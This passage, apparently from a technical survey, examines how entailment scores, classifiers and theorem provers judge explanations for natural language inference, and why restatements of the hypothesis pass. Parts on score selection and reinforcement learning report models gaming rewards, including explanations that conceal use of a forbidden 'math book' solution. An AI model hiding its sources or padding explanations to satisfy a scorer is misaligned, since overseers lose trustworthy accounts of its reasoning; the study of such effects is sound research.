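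If Quine is imperfect, C entails that Hempel is male. If Quine is not imperfect, T′ entails that Hempel is male if he is a philosopher, and C entails that he is male if he is not a philosopher. So T′ and C together entail that Hempel is male. The example also passes the test of independent observations. "Quine is not imperfect" and "Hempel is a philosopher" together make C true, because they make its first half false. They are compatible with T′ and do not entail that Hempel is male.

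Strictly, the explanatory theory is T′, not the original claim that everyone is imperfect. Salmon adds that one could start from the law of diminishing marginal utility of money and use the same method to derive a theory that "explains" the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger.

Kaplan (1961) pointed out in *Explanation Revisited* that the test only required the observations to be possible. In the example above, one of them is false, because under the theory everyone is imperfect, including Quine. Kaplan proved that the test therefore allows explanations based on false statements. Suppose the mercury in a thermometer rose because someone put it in hot water, but a bystander blames a candle flame that was never there. "Someone held a flame to the thermometer" is false, but adding "or the mercury rose" (h) makes the statement true. Together with the law that heated mercury rises, the new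 statement still entails h, but it doesn't explain why the mercury rose.

Kaplan's repair requires C to be a list of simple, true observations, so C cannot contain h as part of an "if" or "or" statement. It also breaks the statement to be explained into parts and does not count a part as directly explained if C already entails it. In the violin pair, the premise already states that someone is a woman and is playing something, so the explanation only has to show why the thing she plays is an instrument. Camburu and colleagues made nearly the same distinction when they told workers to skip whatever the hypothesis repeats from the premise.

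Jaegwon Kim proposed another repair in 1963. In Salmon's account, Kim rewrites C as a list of "or" statements that must all be true, and requires that h entail none of them. This blocks the Everest example, because h entails "not s, or h". Among the violin explanations, the same condition would exclude the copied hypothesis and the bare conditional, because h entails both, but keep "A violin is an instrument". The condition would have to apply only to the explanation. The hypothesis entails part of the premise, that there is a woman, so applying the condition to the premise would also reject the good explanation.

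But Morgan (1970), in *Kim on Deductive Explanation*, showed that Kim's version still allows a trivialisation very similar to the 1961 one.

Salmon regards the 1961 counterexamples as technical defects that technical changes could fix. He traces them to a rule of ordinary logic that lets us infer "p or q" from p, whatever q is. He also doubts that any formal definition of this kind will be adequate. That doubt seems more important for NLI, because the repairs restrict the particular facts in an explanation, but a conditional restatement can also take the form of a law. For example, "Anyone who plays the violin plays an instrument" is general and true, and the deduction fails without it.

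Changing the logic would not be enough. Relevance logics reject inferences whose premises have nothing to do with their conclusions, so a contradiction no longer entails everything. But h still follows from h, and modus ponens still holds.

### Do all valid arguments contain their conclusions?

One objection is that a valid argument never establishes more than its premises contain, so if containing the hypothesis makes an explanation empty, every valid explanation is empty. For example, "A violin is an instrument" and the violin premise together contain the hypothesis, just as a copy of it does.

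The objection is correct about validity, and a theorem of Hempel and Oppenheim makes it precise. In the notation used for NLI, any hypothesis is equivalent to two statements joined by "and":

$$h \;\equiv\; (P \lor h) \land (P \rightarrow h)$$

The premise entails "P or h", and by the earlier proof every valid explanation entails "if P then h". So any explanation, however good, contributes only the conditional restatement to the deduction. The other half, "P or h", follows from both the premise and the hypothesis, so to that extent the hypothesis explains itself. Hempel and Oppenheim call this partial self-explanation. They declined to prohibit it because then only statements that follow from laws alone could be explained, and they saw no natural limit to set between allowing it fully and banning it.

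Hempel and Oppenheim answered the charge of circularity by arguing that the laws in an explanation go far beyond the event to be explained. The violin fact does this, since it also covers violins in shop windows. But going beyond the hypothesis is not enough. In a footnote to the same paper, they consider combining Kepler's laws of planetary motion with Boyle's law of gases. The combination is general and entails more than Kepler's laws, but deriving Kepler's laws from it would not explain them, whereas deriving them from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation would. Hempel and Oppenheim could not state the difference formally and left it as an open problem. The NLI counterpart is "A woman is playing an instrument, and grass is green", which is stronger than the hypothesis but no better as an explanation.

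So "adds nothing" cannot mean "is logically implied", because people don't see every consequence of what they believe. A long proof can teach someone something even though each line follows from axioms she already accepts. Similarly, pointing out that a hypothesis only drops details from its premise may help someone who misread the pair, although it adds no fact about the picture.

### What a test could compare instead

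A workable criterion must compare the explanation with more than the hypothesis it supports, and some useful comparisons are still logical. Every explanation in the table passes the entailment test for the violin pair. In each column, "no" is the desirable answer.

| Explanation | Contradicts P? | Entails h without P? | Follows from h? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violin is an instrument. | no | no | no |
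| A woman is playing an instrument. | no | yes | yes |
| A woman is playing an instrument, and grass is green. | no | yes | no |
| If a woman is playing the violin, a woman is playing an instrument. | no | no | yes |
| No woman is playing the violin. | yes | no | no |
| Anyone who plays the violin plays an instrument. | no | no | no |
| Every woman who smiles is playing an instrument. | no | no | no |

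The middle column concerns dependence on the premise, which evaluators can also test by removing or changing the premise. *Relevance as difference-making* (Schurz, 2023) defends a general version of this idea, in which a relation is relevant if varying the things it connects affects whether it holds. If "It is raining" replaces the violin premise, the copied hypothesis still entails h, so the premise made no difference.

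The last two rows pass all three comparisons. The sentence about smiling women is false, so it would fail a check for truth. The sentence about violin players is true, and whether it explains anything depends on what the reader knows.

Logical definitions of explanation do not take the reader into account. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon describes how ordinary-language philosophers attacked Hempel's approach for this reason, arguing that an explanation can satisfy one person and be useless to another. Michael Scriven gave the example of a car radiator that burst because someone left the car out overnight at 10°F without antifreeze, and he thought this explanation was complete as it stood. Hempel accepted that people may leave out a law that everyone present knows, but insisted that the full explanation includes it.

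Sylvain Bromberger described a person who needs an explanation as someone who believes her question has a right answer but has a decisive objection to every answer she can think of. His example was the question of why kettles hum just before the water boils. "Because they hum just before the water boils" could not help such a person, since she already had that sentence in mind when she asked.

This standard creates a difficulty for NLI. Almost every adult knows that violins are instruments, so the explanation from e-SNLI tells them nothing new either. An evaluator therefore has to specify a reader. Let K be what that reader already knows, and require that

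$$K \cup P \not\models h \quad\text{and}\quad K \cup P \cup E \models h.$$

If K includes the fact that a violin is an instrument, the first requirement fails, and no explanation of the pair can succeed. If K leaves it out, "A violin is an instrument" meets both requirements, but so does a copy of the hypothesis. The evaluator must also ask whether this reader could accept E on grounds other than h. The reader can confirm in a dictionary that a violin is an instrument. To accept the copied hypothesis, the reader would need some other reason to believe that the woman is playing an instrument, and the copy does not supply one.

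## Scores from trained entailment classifiers

A trained classifier applies no rules of logic. It is a neural network that has learned, from thousands of labelled pairs like those in SNLI, which pairs people call entailments. To score an explanation, an evaluator usually puts the explanation where the premise would go and the answer where the hypothesis would go. The network reads the two texts together and outputs one number for each label: z_E for entailment, z_N for neutral and z_C for contradiction. A standard formula turns these into probabilities:

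$$p(\text{entailment}) = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E}+e^{z_N}+e^{z_C}}$$

If the three numbers are 5, 1 and 0, the probability of entailment is about .98.

*Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022) uses a classifier in this way to test whether a model's rationale entails a sentence of the form "The answer to [question] is [answer]". On QuoRef, a reading comprehension dataset, 64% of the rationales from a smaller "student" model entailed its answers, against 47% for the larger model that taught it. The paper calls this measure consistency. It can detect when a rationale points to one answer and the model gives another, but a rationale that only repeats the model's answer also counts as consistent.

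In the violin pair, "A violin is an instrument" should score low without the premise, because it mentions neither a woman nor anyone playing. The restatement, "A woman is playing an instrument", should score close to 1. Such a score would therefore rank the restatement above the explanation that gives a reason.

Adding the premise removes that disadvantage, but the premise alone should score close to 1, because the classifier was trained on labels from people who already accept that a woman playing the violin is playing an instrument. The explanation "A violin is an instrument" would then pass, but an irrelevant one such as "Grass is green" probably would too.

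### Identical sentences

In *Math Natural Language Inference*, De Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest kind of restatement by giving language models pairs in which the same mathematical sentence was both premise and hypothesis. One model got one of 180 pairs wrong, and a larger run had 3 errors in 2,312 pairs.

In the pair from the first run, both sentences were "We do not include any guiding examples." The model output "neutral", on the grounds that the sentences were identical and so there was no inference between them. This answer is wrong because a sentence entails itself, although the reasoning is almost right as a description of explanations that only restate the hypothesis.

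These were general language models following a prompt. A classifier trained on entailment is unlikely to do much worse, given its training data. Every sentence entails itself, so a perfect classifier would correctly give every copy the top score, and better classifiers will not fix the problem.

### Word overlap

Classifiers also tend to score a text highly just because it shares words with the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for the cause in MNLI, a training dataset like SNLI that covers several genres. Among pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, they found 2,158 in which the premise entails the hypothesis and 261 in which it does not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could learn to treat these negations as a special case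 and otherwise rely on word overlap.

To find out whether networks did this, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs with high word overlap, half of which are entailments. An example of a non-entailment is "The doctor was paid by the actor" paired with "The doctor paid the actor". Four networks trained on MNLI got nearly all the entailments right. On the non-entailments, where guessing would give 50%, their accuracy was mostly below 10%. BERT, the strongest of the four, got every pair wrong when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object.

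Newer models do much better but still show the tendency. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, report 76.2% on HANS for Qwen3-235B and 73.7% for Gemma 3 27B, both without worked examples in the prompt. They also gave GPT-5.1 3,000 MNLI pairs whose texts were very similar in meaning, where each label was correct for a third of the pairs. It chose "entailment" for 40.7% of them.

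Sun and colleagues then wrote pairs that combine several cues for entailment, such as high overlap and a hypothesis shorter than its premise. Claude Opus 4.7, with extended reasoning, correctly labelled 82.3% of the pairs with three cues and 63.4% of those with five.

New datasets can still teach classifiers to rely on word overlap. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule based only on word overlap correctly predicted 57% of the labels before filtering, compared with about a third for random guessing among the three labels. On the hardest filtered subset, the rule correctly predicted 40%.

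The cue also affects models that don't use NLI labels. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared the numerical representations that models compute for sentences. Even models trained to measure similarity of meaning often placed a sentence closer to one with similar words but a different meaning than to its paraphrase, especially when only an attribute or relation had changed.

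For explanations, the shortcut matters most when a near-copy does not quite entail the hypothesis. In a mathematical example from De Paiva and colleagues, the premise is that "magnetic monopoles" form an abelian group (a kind of algebraic structure), and the hypothesis is that "monopoles" do. Their mathematicians labelled the pair neutral because the premise covers only the magnetic kind, but the models classified it as entailment. Dropping a detail is harmless when the hypothesis is that children are laughing, but dropping "magnetic" widens the claim. An explanation with the same flaw would probably pass too, because so many of its words match the hypothesis.

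### Assertion and support in the study of multimodal judges

Cai and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on what these scores respond to. They studied 14 judges, which are models that look at an image, a question and a proposed answer and decide whether the answer is right. They added explanations in favour of the answers and measured how the judges reacted. The main set had 180 answers, 96 of them wrong.

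The researchers used RoBERTa-large, a network trained on MNLI, to estimate how strongly each explanation entails "The answer is X", where X is the proposed answer. They also asked people to rate a sample of the explanations from 1 to 5 on how well they read as reasoning for the answer. The last two rows of the table are controls.

| Text shown to the judge | How it was written | Mean entailment score | Effect on judges | Human rating |
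|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | A model sees the answer and explains why it is the answer | .695 | Reject 12.7 points fewer wrong answers | not rated |
| Persuasive explanation (two versions) | A model rewrites a chain of thought to win the reader over | .595 and .597 | Reject 12.5 points fewer | 4.38 and 4.57 |
| Chain of thought | A model reasons step by step and gives its answer in a separate field | .489 | Reject 13.8 points fewer | 4.67 |
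| Generic text | A fixed template with no details about the question | .002 | Slightly more inclined to reject | 1.96 |
| Mismatched text | A chain of thought from another question | .032 | Much more inclined to reject | 1.88 |

The score clearly separates text that argues for the answer from text that does not, but it does not seem to reflect how good the argument is.

Rewriting the chains of thought as persuasive explanations raised the mean score by about .11, even though the model that rewrote them was told to preserve the original evidence, not to solve the problem again, and not to invent visual details. In one of the two versions, the model did not see the image.

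The most likely reason is that the rewritten texts state the answer more openly. The plain explanations also fit this account, since their prompt supplied the answer and asked why it was correct, and the paper's example includes the words "Ethiopia is the correct choice". There is less need for a chain of thought to state the answer, because the answer goes in its own field, although the paper's example does name the country at the end.

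This is an inference, because Cai and colleagues interpret the score as strength of support and did not count how often each kind of text states the answer outright. Rewriting could also have made the reasoning easier to follow. The human ratings don't show this, since people rated chains of thought higher than both versions of the persuasive explanation, even though chains of thought had a lower entailment score. But each rating is based on only 11 or 12 items, so the order could be due to chance.

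The judges' behaviour does not follow the entailment score either. Chains of thought scored lowest of the three main kinds of explanation but influenced the judges slightly more than the others did. That difference, about one percentage point, is too small to establish a ranking, but the .2 gap in entailment did not produce a matching gap in influence.

A high score also cannot indicate that the answer is right, because the classifier never sees the image. The published overall mean is .695. Even if every plain explanation of a correct answer had scored a perfect 1, explanations of the 96 wrong answers would have had to average about .43 to produce that mean.

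### How Entailer scores a proof

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, made an entailment score part of a system that answers science questions. Entailer turns each candidate answer into a hypothesis and looks for a decomposition, a set of simpler statements that together entail it. It decomposed "A suit of armor conducts electricity" into "A suit of armor is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity". It can decompose those statements in turn, producing an entailment tree.

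A single language model writes the statements, estimates whether each one is true, and estimates whether they entail the hypothesis. Tafjord and colleagues call the estimate of truth the model's belief. For a decomposition E made up of statements e₁, e₂ and so on, the score of the proof is

$$s_{\text{proof}}(h) = s_{\text{ent}}(E \Rightarrow h)\times\prod_i s(e_i),$$

where s_ent is the entailment score and s(eᵢ) is the belief in a statement, or the score of that statement's own proof if that is higher. Below the top of the tree, the search keeps a proof only if it scores higher than the model's direct belief in the statement being proved.

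The armor example shows the purpose of this rule. Suppose the model's belief in the hypothesis is 0.70, its beliefs in the two statements are 0.98 and 0.97, and the entailment score is 0.98. (The figures here and in the next few paragraphs are invented.) The proof scores 0.93, which is higher than 0.70, so the search replaces an uncertain claim with two that have higher belief scores.

Now suppose the model's belief in h is 0.90 and the decomposition is a verbatim copy of h, so the belief in the copy is also 0.90. With an entailment score of 0.99, the proof scores 0.89, and the search rejects it. Since no entailment score can exceed 1, a copy with no further proof of its own can never score higher than direct belief in h.

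A paraphrase can. Language models do not always give the same estimate for two sentences with the same meaning, and Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that a model's beliefs may be inconsistent. If the belief in the paraphrase is 0.97 and the entailment score is 0.99, then

$$0.97 \times 0.99 \approx 0.96,$$

which is above 0.90, so the search keeps the proof. The extra confidence comes entirely from the change of wording. Nothing in the formula compares a statement with the hypothesis to see whether it says anything different.

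At the top of the tree, Entailer lacks even the protection against exact copies, because it must produce at least one step of proof for the original hypothesis and so accepts a proof that scores below direct belief. In its best configuration, it samples six decompositions there and takes the one with the highest score. A genuine decomposition into two statements with beliefs of 0.95 each and an entailment score of 0.98 would score 0.88 and lose to the copy above, which scores 0.89. Each additional statement multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1, which favours a single sentence that repeats the hypothesis.

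Entailer accepted some restatements as proofs. From the 500 questions in the OpenBookQA test set, Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 that Entailer got wrong although the model's direct answer was right. They classed 20%, or about ten, as near-tautologies, in which one statement nearly repeats the hypothesis. Because the sample covers only this kind of failure, it does not show how many of Entailer's successful proofs had the same defect.

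Accuracy would not reveal whether a system's explanations only restate the hypothesis. In its best configuration, Entailer answered 75.2% of the OpenBookQA questions correctly, the same as the model's direct answers. Tafjord and colleagues reasonably take this to mean that using proofs does not reduce accuracy, but a system that merely reworded each hypothesis and rated the result would also score close to the accuracy of its direct answers.

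### Selecting explanations by their score

A flawed score does more damage when it decides which explanations people see. Suppose a model restates the hypothesis in one of every ten explanations, and restatements always receive the highest entailment score. If a developer samples 16 explanations and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it is a restatement is

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81.$$

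The selection has turned an occasional fault into the usual output, although the model itself has not changed.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often explanations restate the hypothesis after selection or training on an entailment score. The claim that such selection or training favours restatements is therefore a prediction, and it depends on restatements scoring higher than real explanations. If both score .99, the score gives little basis for choosing between them.

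Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, measured a similar effect with a different score. They gave Llama 3.1 8B mathematics problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. They then sampled up to 16 responses per problem and kept the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people like. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that disclosed use of the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model's only input was the text, so its score could not reflect whether an explanation was honest about the source of the answer. Similarly, an entailment classifier's score cannot reflect whether a statement of the answer rests on any reason.

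### Training on the score

Reinforcement learning gradually adjusts a model to write text that receives a higher numerical reward. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used a classifier's entailment probability as the reward for summaries of news articles. They also penalized the model for departing from how it wrote before this training.

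It is possible to work out where the same reward would lead if it were applied to explanations. Let π₀(E) be the probability that the original model writes explanation E, let p(E) be the classifier's entailment probability, and let α be the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(E)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where KL measures how far the new model π has moved from the original. The best solution is

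$$\pi^*(E) \;\propto\; \pi_0(E)\; p(E)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

Each explanation keeps its original probability, multiplied by a power of its entailment score.

Roit and colleagues used α = 0.2 and α = 0.1, which give powers of 4 and 9. Suppose again that 10% of the original model's explanations are restatements, with an entailment score of .99, and that the rest score .50, about the average for chains of thought in the study of judges. Restatements would then make up 63% of the trained model's explanations at α = 0.2 and 98% at α = 0.1. Real training only approximates the best solution, so these figures indicate the direction and possible size of the effect.

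The penalty helps preserve good explanations only if the original model already writes them. A model that learned to explain from e-SNLI would probably restate the hypothesis often from the start, since Valentino and colleagues classified 31% of their sample as mostly repeating the conclusion. The penalty for restating more often would then be small.

The results from Roit and colleagues are partly reassuring. In their set-up, the article is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis, so a model can easily get a high reward by claiming less. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, did this and wrote summaries half as long as the reference summaries. The two larger models shortened theirs only slightly. The researchers examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict had changed during training and found that 27 had lost a detail such as a time or place.

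For the largest model, with the weaker penalty, the share of summaries that the classifier accepted rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. Human raters were much stricter, but the share they judged fully supported by the article also rose, from 27.3% to 56.6%. They also found the summaries better at picking out what mattered. So training on an entailment score does not always ruin the text.

An entailment reward may work less well for explanations than for summaries, because the roles are reversed. The generated text is now the premise, so the easy way to get a high reward is to add the conclusion to it. A summary can still be good if it leaves out a detail, but a text that leaves out the reason is not an explanation.

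*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) provides more recent evidence that explanations can collapse when the reward ignores reasons, although its reward was not an entailment score. The model was rewarded for giving the correct final label. Its reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and its responses became short statements of the label.

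A developer can reduce the risk by not letting the model write the explanation freely. *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal* (2024) also trains with an entailment classifier, but its system selects sentences from a source document. If a selected sentence states the answer outright, it is a legitimate reason to accept that answer, because the sentence comes from the document rather than from the model.

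## Scores from theorem provers

Word overlap gives an explanation no advantage with a theorem prover. A prover accepts only conclusions it can derive from the premises by the rules of logic, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would not support "The doctor paid the actor", provided the translation into logic is correct. In 2024, Quan and colleagues introduced Explanation-Refiner, which uses the proof checker Isabelle both to score explanations and to repair those that fail. They followed it with Faithful-Refiner in 2025.

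### How Explanation-Refiner repairs an explanation

The system works in rounds:

1. A language model translates the premise, explanation and hypothesis into logic. If Isabelle reports errors such as a missing bracket, the model gets up to three attempts to fix them.
2. The model argues informally from the premise to the hypothesis, notes which explanatory sentences it needs, and turns the argument into a formal proof.
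3. Isabelle checks the proof. If every line holds, the system accepts the explanation as valid.
4. If a line fails, the system removes explanatory sentences that the proof did not need. The model sees the first failed line and rewrites the rest.

The next round starts with a new translation, and the system allows up to ten rounds of repair.

In one published example, the premise describes a bartender dressed in black, and the hypothesis is "A person in black". The original explanation was "A bartender, who is a person, is wearing black". One step of the model's proof was meant to show that the bartender in the premise is a person. This step failed because the model had translated the explanation as a claim about *some* bartender, who might not be the one in the premise.

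The model then split the explanation into two sentences, one stating that a bartender is a person and the other that a person wearing black is in black. The proof failed again because the premise has "dressed" where the explanation has "wearing", and a prover treats these as unrelated symbols. For the third version, the model changed "wearing" to "dressed", and Isabelle accepted the proof.

The first rewrite supplied a general fact about bartenders, but the second only copied a word from the premise. The prover does not treat synonyms as equivalent, so a successful repair has to connect the exact terms of the premise with those of the hypothesis. A conditional restatement does this by definition, so the method makes the model more likely to write one.

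Quan and colleagues tested the system on 100 items from each of three datasets. With GPT-4, the share of explanations accepted as valid rose from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, from 12% to 55% on QASC and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree.

### What changed in Faithful-Refiner

In Faithful-Refiner, Quan and colleagues have the model parse each sentence's grammar before translating it, and they add checks on the translation. The system no longer relies on the model for a proof. Sledgehammer, a tool within Isabelle, first calls several automatic provers to search for any proof.

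If the provers find no proof, the model writes a proof sketch. It first extracts statements and the relations between them from the explanation, and a program called SymPy derives what else follows. For example, if rain makes the grass wet, and wet grass keeps children from playing outside, SymPy derives that rain keeps children from playing outside. The provers then try to prove each step of the sketch, which shows where the argument fails.

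One premise describes a man and a woman on a park bench, and the hypothesis is "People outside". The explanation is that a man and a woman are at the park. The proof fails at the step to "outside" because nothing connects parks with being outdoors. A model could repair this by adding that parks are outdoors and that men and women are people. It could also turn the failed step into a sentence: "If a man and a woman are at the park, people are outside." The second repair is easier because the feedback already contains the step and a comment describing it.

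The table compares the two systems when both use DeepSeek-V3, a language model from late 2024. Each pair of figures gives the share of explanations accepted before and after repair, again for 100 items per dataset.

| Dataset | Explanation-Refiner | Faithful-Refiner | Average rounds, Faithful-Refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 25% → 69% | 41% → 95% | 1.50 |
| QASC | 4% → 38% | 17% → 90% | 2.53 |
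| WorldTree | 3% → 31% | 7% → 73% | 3.55 |

Much of the improvement came from the detailed feedback. When the researchers told the model only whether the proof had succeeded, the final figure for WorldTree was 41% instead of 73%.

The 95% means that the provers eventually proved the translated hypothesis from the translated premise and explanation for 95 of the 100 e-SNLI pairs. In more than half of those cases, they succeeded only after the system had changed something. The figure therefore does not measure the quality of the human explanations or show whether the new sentences explain anything.

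Even the figures before repair depend heavily on the translation. Across the two systems and four language models, the share of the same e-SNLI explanations accepted at the outset ranged from 13% to 41%. Human annotators had judged about 63% of a similar sample valid. In the 2024 study, an older model, Llama 2 70B, ended with 7% of its e-SNLI explanations accepted when it did everything itself, and 65% when GPT-4 translated them.

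### Tracing a restatement through the pipeline

Neither study tested the systems on deliberate restatements, but the published steps make it possible to work out what would happen. Suppose the explanation for the violin pair is "A woman is playing an instrument". A correct translation gives the axiom

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists e\,(\text{Woman}(x) \land \text{Instrument}(y) \land \text{Playing}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e,x) \land \text{Patient}(e,y)),$$

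which is also the translation of the hypothesis. The provers need one step and do not use the premise. Faithful-Refiner would accept the explanation in the first round, so the model would never rewrite it.

Explanation-Refiner might reject the same restatement. In the bartender example, the goal was to prove that someone is a person and in black, which follows immediately from the first axiom, that someone is a bartender, a person and in black. But the model wrote a longer proof that began with the premise, and Isabelle checked only that proof. An automatic search should find the short proof, so the change that helps Faithful-Refiner recognise valid arguments also makes it more likely to accept restatements.

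Suppose the explanation contains two sentences, "A violin is an instrument" and "A woman is playing an instrument". The hypothesis follows from the first sentence together with the premise, and from the second sentence alone. Quan and colleagues keep only the explanatory sentences that the proof uses, and they don't say which proof the system uses when there are several. Requiring a minimal set of sentences would not decide between the proofs, because each sentence is a minimal set by itself. The proof from the restatement is shorter, and if the system uses that proof, it keeps the restatement and deletes the fact about violins.

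A published example that involves no restatement shows how this pruning can remove relevant information. The hypothesis is that a forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland. Proving either half of an "or" statement is enough, and the provers proved that the deer leave, using six of the nine explanatory sentences. The pruning rule would drop the sentence about fire harming living things, which is the best reason to think that deer might die.

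The researchers also measure the "utility" of repairs, which is the share of new sentences that the next proof uses. Utility was consistently higher for Faithful-Refiner than for Explanation-Refiner. But if the model added "A woman is playing an instrument" and the next proof used it, that sentence would count towards utility just as "A violin is an instrument" would.

A conditional restatement takes a slightly different path. "If a woman is playing the violin, she is playing an instrument" could become

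$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall e\,(\text{Woman}(x) \land \text{Violin}(y) \land \text{Playing}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e,x) \land \text{Patient}(e,y) \rightarrow \text{Instrument}(y)).$$

This proof uses the premise as well as the explanation, just like the proof from "A violin is an instrument".

Isabelle's output lists the statements a proof relies on, so developers could at least flag proofs that never use the premise. This check would catch the copied hypothesis but miss the conditional. It would also help little with QASC and WorldTree, where a question may have no context to serve as a premise.

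When the premise alone is enough to prove the hypothesis, as in the laughing children pair, the proof may use no explanatory sentences, and the pruning rule would then remove the whole explanation.

### The safeguards and what they catch

Faithful-Refiner has three checks on the translation. One has Isabelle find syntax errors, which the model gets up to five attempts to correct.

Another check tests for contradictions. The system replaces the hypothesis with "False", and the provers try to prove that instead. If they succeed, the remaining statements contradict each other. This should catch an explanation such as "No woman is playing the violin", because it contradicts the premise, which is still in the problem.

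In the third check, the language model compares words such as "all" and "some" in the translation with world knowledge. In the prompt's example, the translation had turned "Many consumers feed at more than one trophic level" into a claim about all consumers, and the model corrects it to a claim about some. The same check might catch the false explanation "Every woman who smiles is playing an instrument", which passes all the purely logical comparisons, because the proof would fail if the model weakened "every" to "some".

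A copied hypothesis passes all three checks. It is well formed, it agrees with the premise, and "a woman" correctly becomes "some woman".

The quantifier check also misses some of the errors it is meant to find. In the deer example, the translation of "Natural disasters can cause animals to leave an environment" states that for every natural disaster, every animal leaves every environment, and the accepted proof depends on this error.

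Turning off the quantifier check hardly affected how many explanations the system accepted. With DeepSeek-V3, the final acceptance rates without the check were 96% on e-SNLI, 93% on QASC and 70% on WorldTree. The researchers also examined samples of 100 translations by hand. On QASC, 35% had quantifier errors without the check, compared with 15% in a variant that kept the check but lacked syntax repair. Wrong quantifiers can turn true sentences into false axioms, but the acceptance rate barely reflected this difference in errors.

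The human reviewers also looked for variable errors, such as swapping the player and the thing played, and implication errors, such as reversing an "if". They compared each formula with the sentence it was meant to translate, so an accurate translation of a restatement contains none of these errors.

The prompts printed in the two papers include no instruction against restating the hypothesis. The papers shorten their prompts, however, and the full versions in the public code could include one. One of the examples printed in Explanation-Refiner is itself a conditional restatement: "A cute couple at a club means a couple is at a club." But that example is meant to teach the model to fix a syntax error, not to write explanations.

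In 2024, Quan and colleagues asked human judges whether the explanations that Explanation-Refiner produced with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 merely repeated or paraphrased the premise and hypothesis. The judges found no such explanations on e-SNLI and relatively few on the other datasets, most of them on WorldTree. This is the most direct evidence that the repair process does not usually produce bare restatements.

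The result for e-SNLI is still surprising, since about half of the valid human explanations in the earlier study were redundant. Explanation-Refiner may have rejected and rewritten many of the redundant ones because the model wrote an unsuitable proof, as it did for the bartender. The judges also assessed each explanation as a whole, so one that included "A bartender is a person", which adds a fact, would probably pass even if its other sentence were a conditional restatement. The 2025 study reports no comparable evaluation for Faithful-Refiner, whose automatic proof search is more likely to accept a restatement at the outset.

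### Repairing one step of an entailment tree

*Decompose-and-Formalise* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) breaks the argument up before checking it. In its system, LLM-TP Tree, a language model proposes intermediate conclusions that lead from the premises to the hypothesis, forming an entailment tree. The model then splits each sentence into simpler statements, and a trained NLI classifier checks that the original sentence entails each one, using a threshold of .9. The prover checks the tree from bottom to top, and when a step fails, the model repairs only the sentences involved in that step.

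This structure gives some protection against restatement. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the intermediate conclusions, the prover must establish

$$P \cup \{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_{j-1}\} \vdash \delta_j$$

for each of them, where ⊢ means that the prover can derive the right side from the left. The model could propose the hypothesis itself as an intermediate conclusion, but the prover would then have to derive it from the premises. In the earlier systems, every explanatory sentence became an axiom and needed no proof.

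The protection does not cover new premises, which the model may add during repair. In the main worked example, the premises are that Rosa is the daughter of Jose, a building contractor, and that a building contractor oversees a construction site. The hypothesis is that Rosa is the daughter of someone responsible for overseeing traffic. An ordinary reader would call this neutral, because none of the premises mention traffic.

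The system gives the unsupported hypothesis a complete formal proof by adding two premises. The first, "Jose is a person", is true, and the proof needs it. The second is that anyone responsible for overseeing a construction site is also responsible for overseeing traffic. This restates the failed step as a conditional that covers everyone, and it is implausible as a general claim.

The worked examples for all three systems contain a mixture of background facts and conditional restatements:

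| System | Hypothesis | Sentence from a repair | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner | There is a lady with a book. | Women can be called ladies. | Background fact |
| Explanation-Refiner | There is a lady with a book. | A woman perusing a photo album is with a book. | Conditional restatement |
| Explanation-Refiner | A person in black | A person dressed in black is in black. | Conditional restatement |
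| Faithful-Refiner | Some viruses have a coating of phospholipids. | An envelope can be considered a type of coating. | Background fact |
| Faithful-Refiner | A forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland. | A forest fire is a kind of wildfire. | Background fact |
| LLM-TP Tree | Rosa's father oversees traffic. | Jose is a person. | Background fact |
| LLM-TP Tree | Rosa's father oversees traffic. | Anyone who oversees a construction site oversees traffic. | Conditional restatement |

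Researchers choose examples to illustrate a method, so these seven sentences can't show how common each type is. But how common they are matters for the scores, because most of the successes on realistic text come after repair. On 150 items from EntailmentBank, a dataset of science explanations, LLM-TP Tree with the model Qwen3-Max proved 22.67% of the hypotheses before repair. After repair it proved 78.67%, compared with 52% for Faithful-Refiner. The system therefore changed something in 84 of the 118 arguments it finally accepted, and Quan and colleagues do not report how many of those changes resemble the premise about traffic.

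For EntailmentBank arguments that should take five steps, the researchers report that successful proofs averaged about 3 steps with Explanation-Refiner, 3.4 to 3.7 with Faithful-Refiner and 4.7 to 4.9 with LLM-TP Tree, depending on the language model. They conclude that the older systems tend to collapse long explanations into short ones. A conditional that jumps from the premises straight to the hypothesis would shorten a proof in this way, but so would a legitimate shortcut. Such a jump is less likely in a proof of the expected length, but an argument could still have five steps and use a separate conditional restatement for each.

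## Measuring whether an explanation adds information

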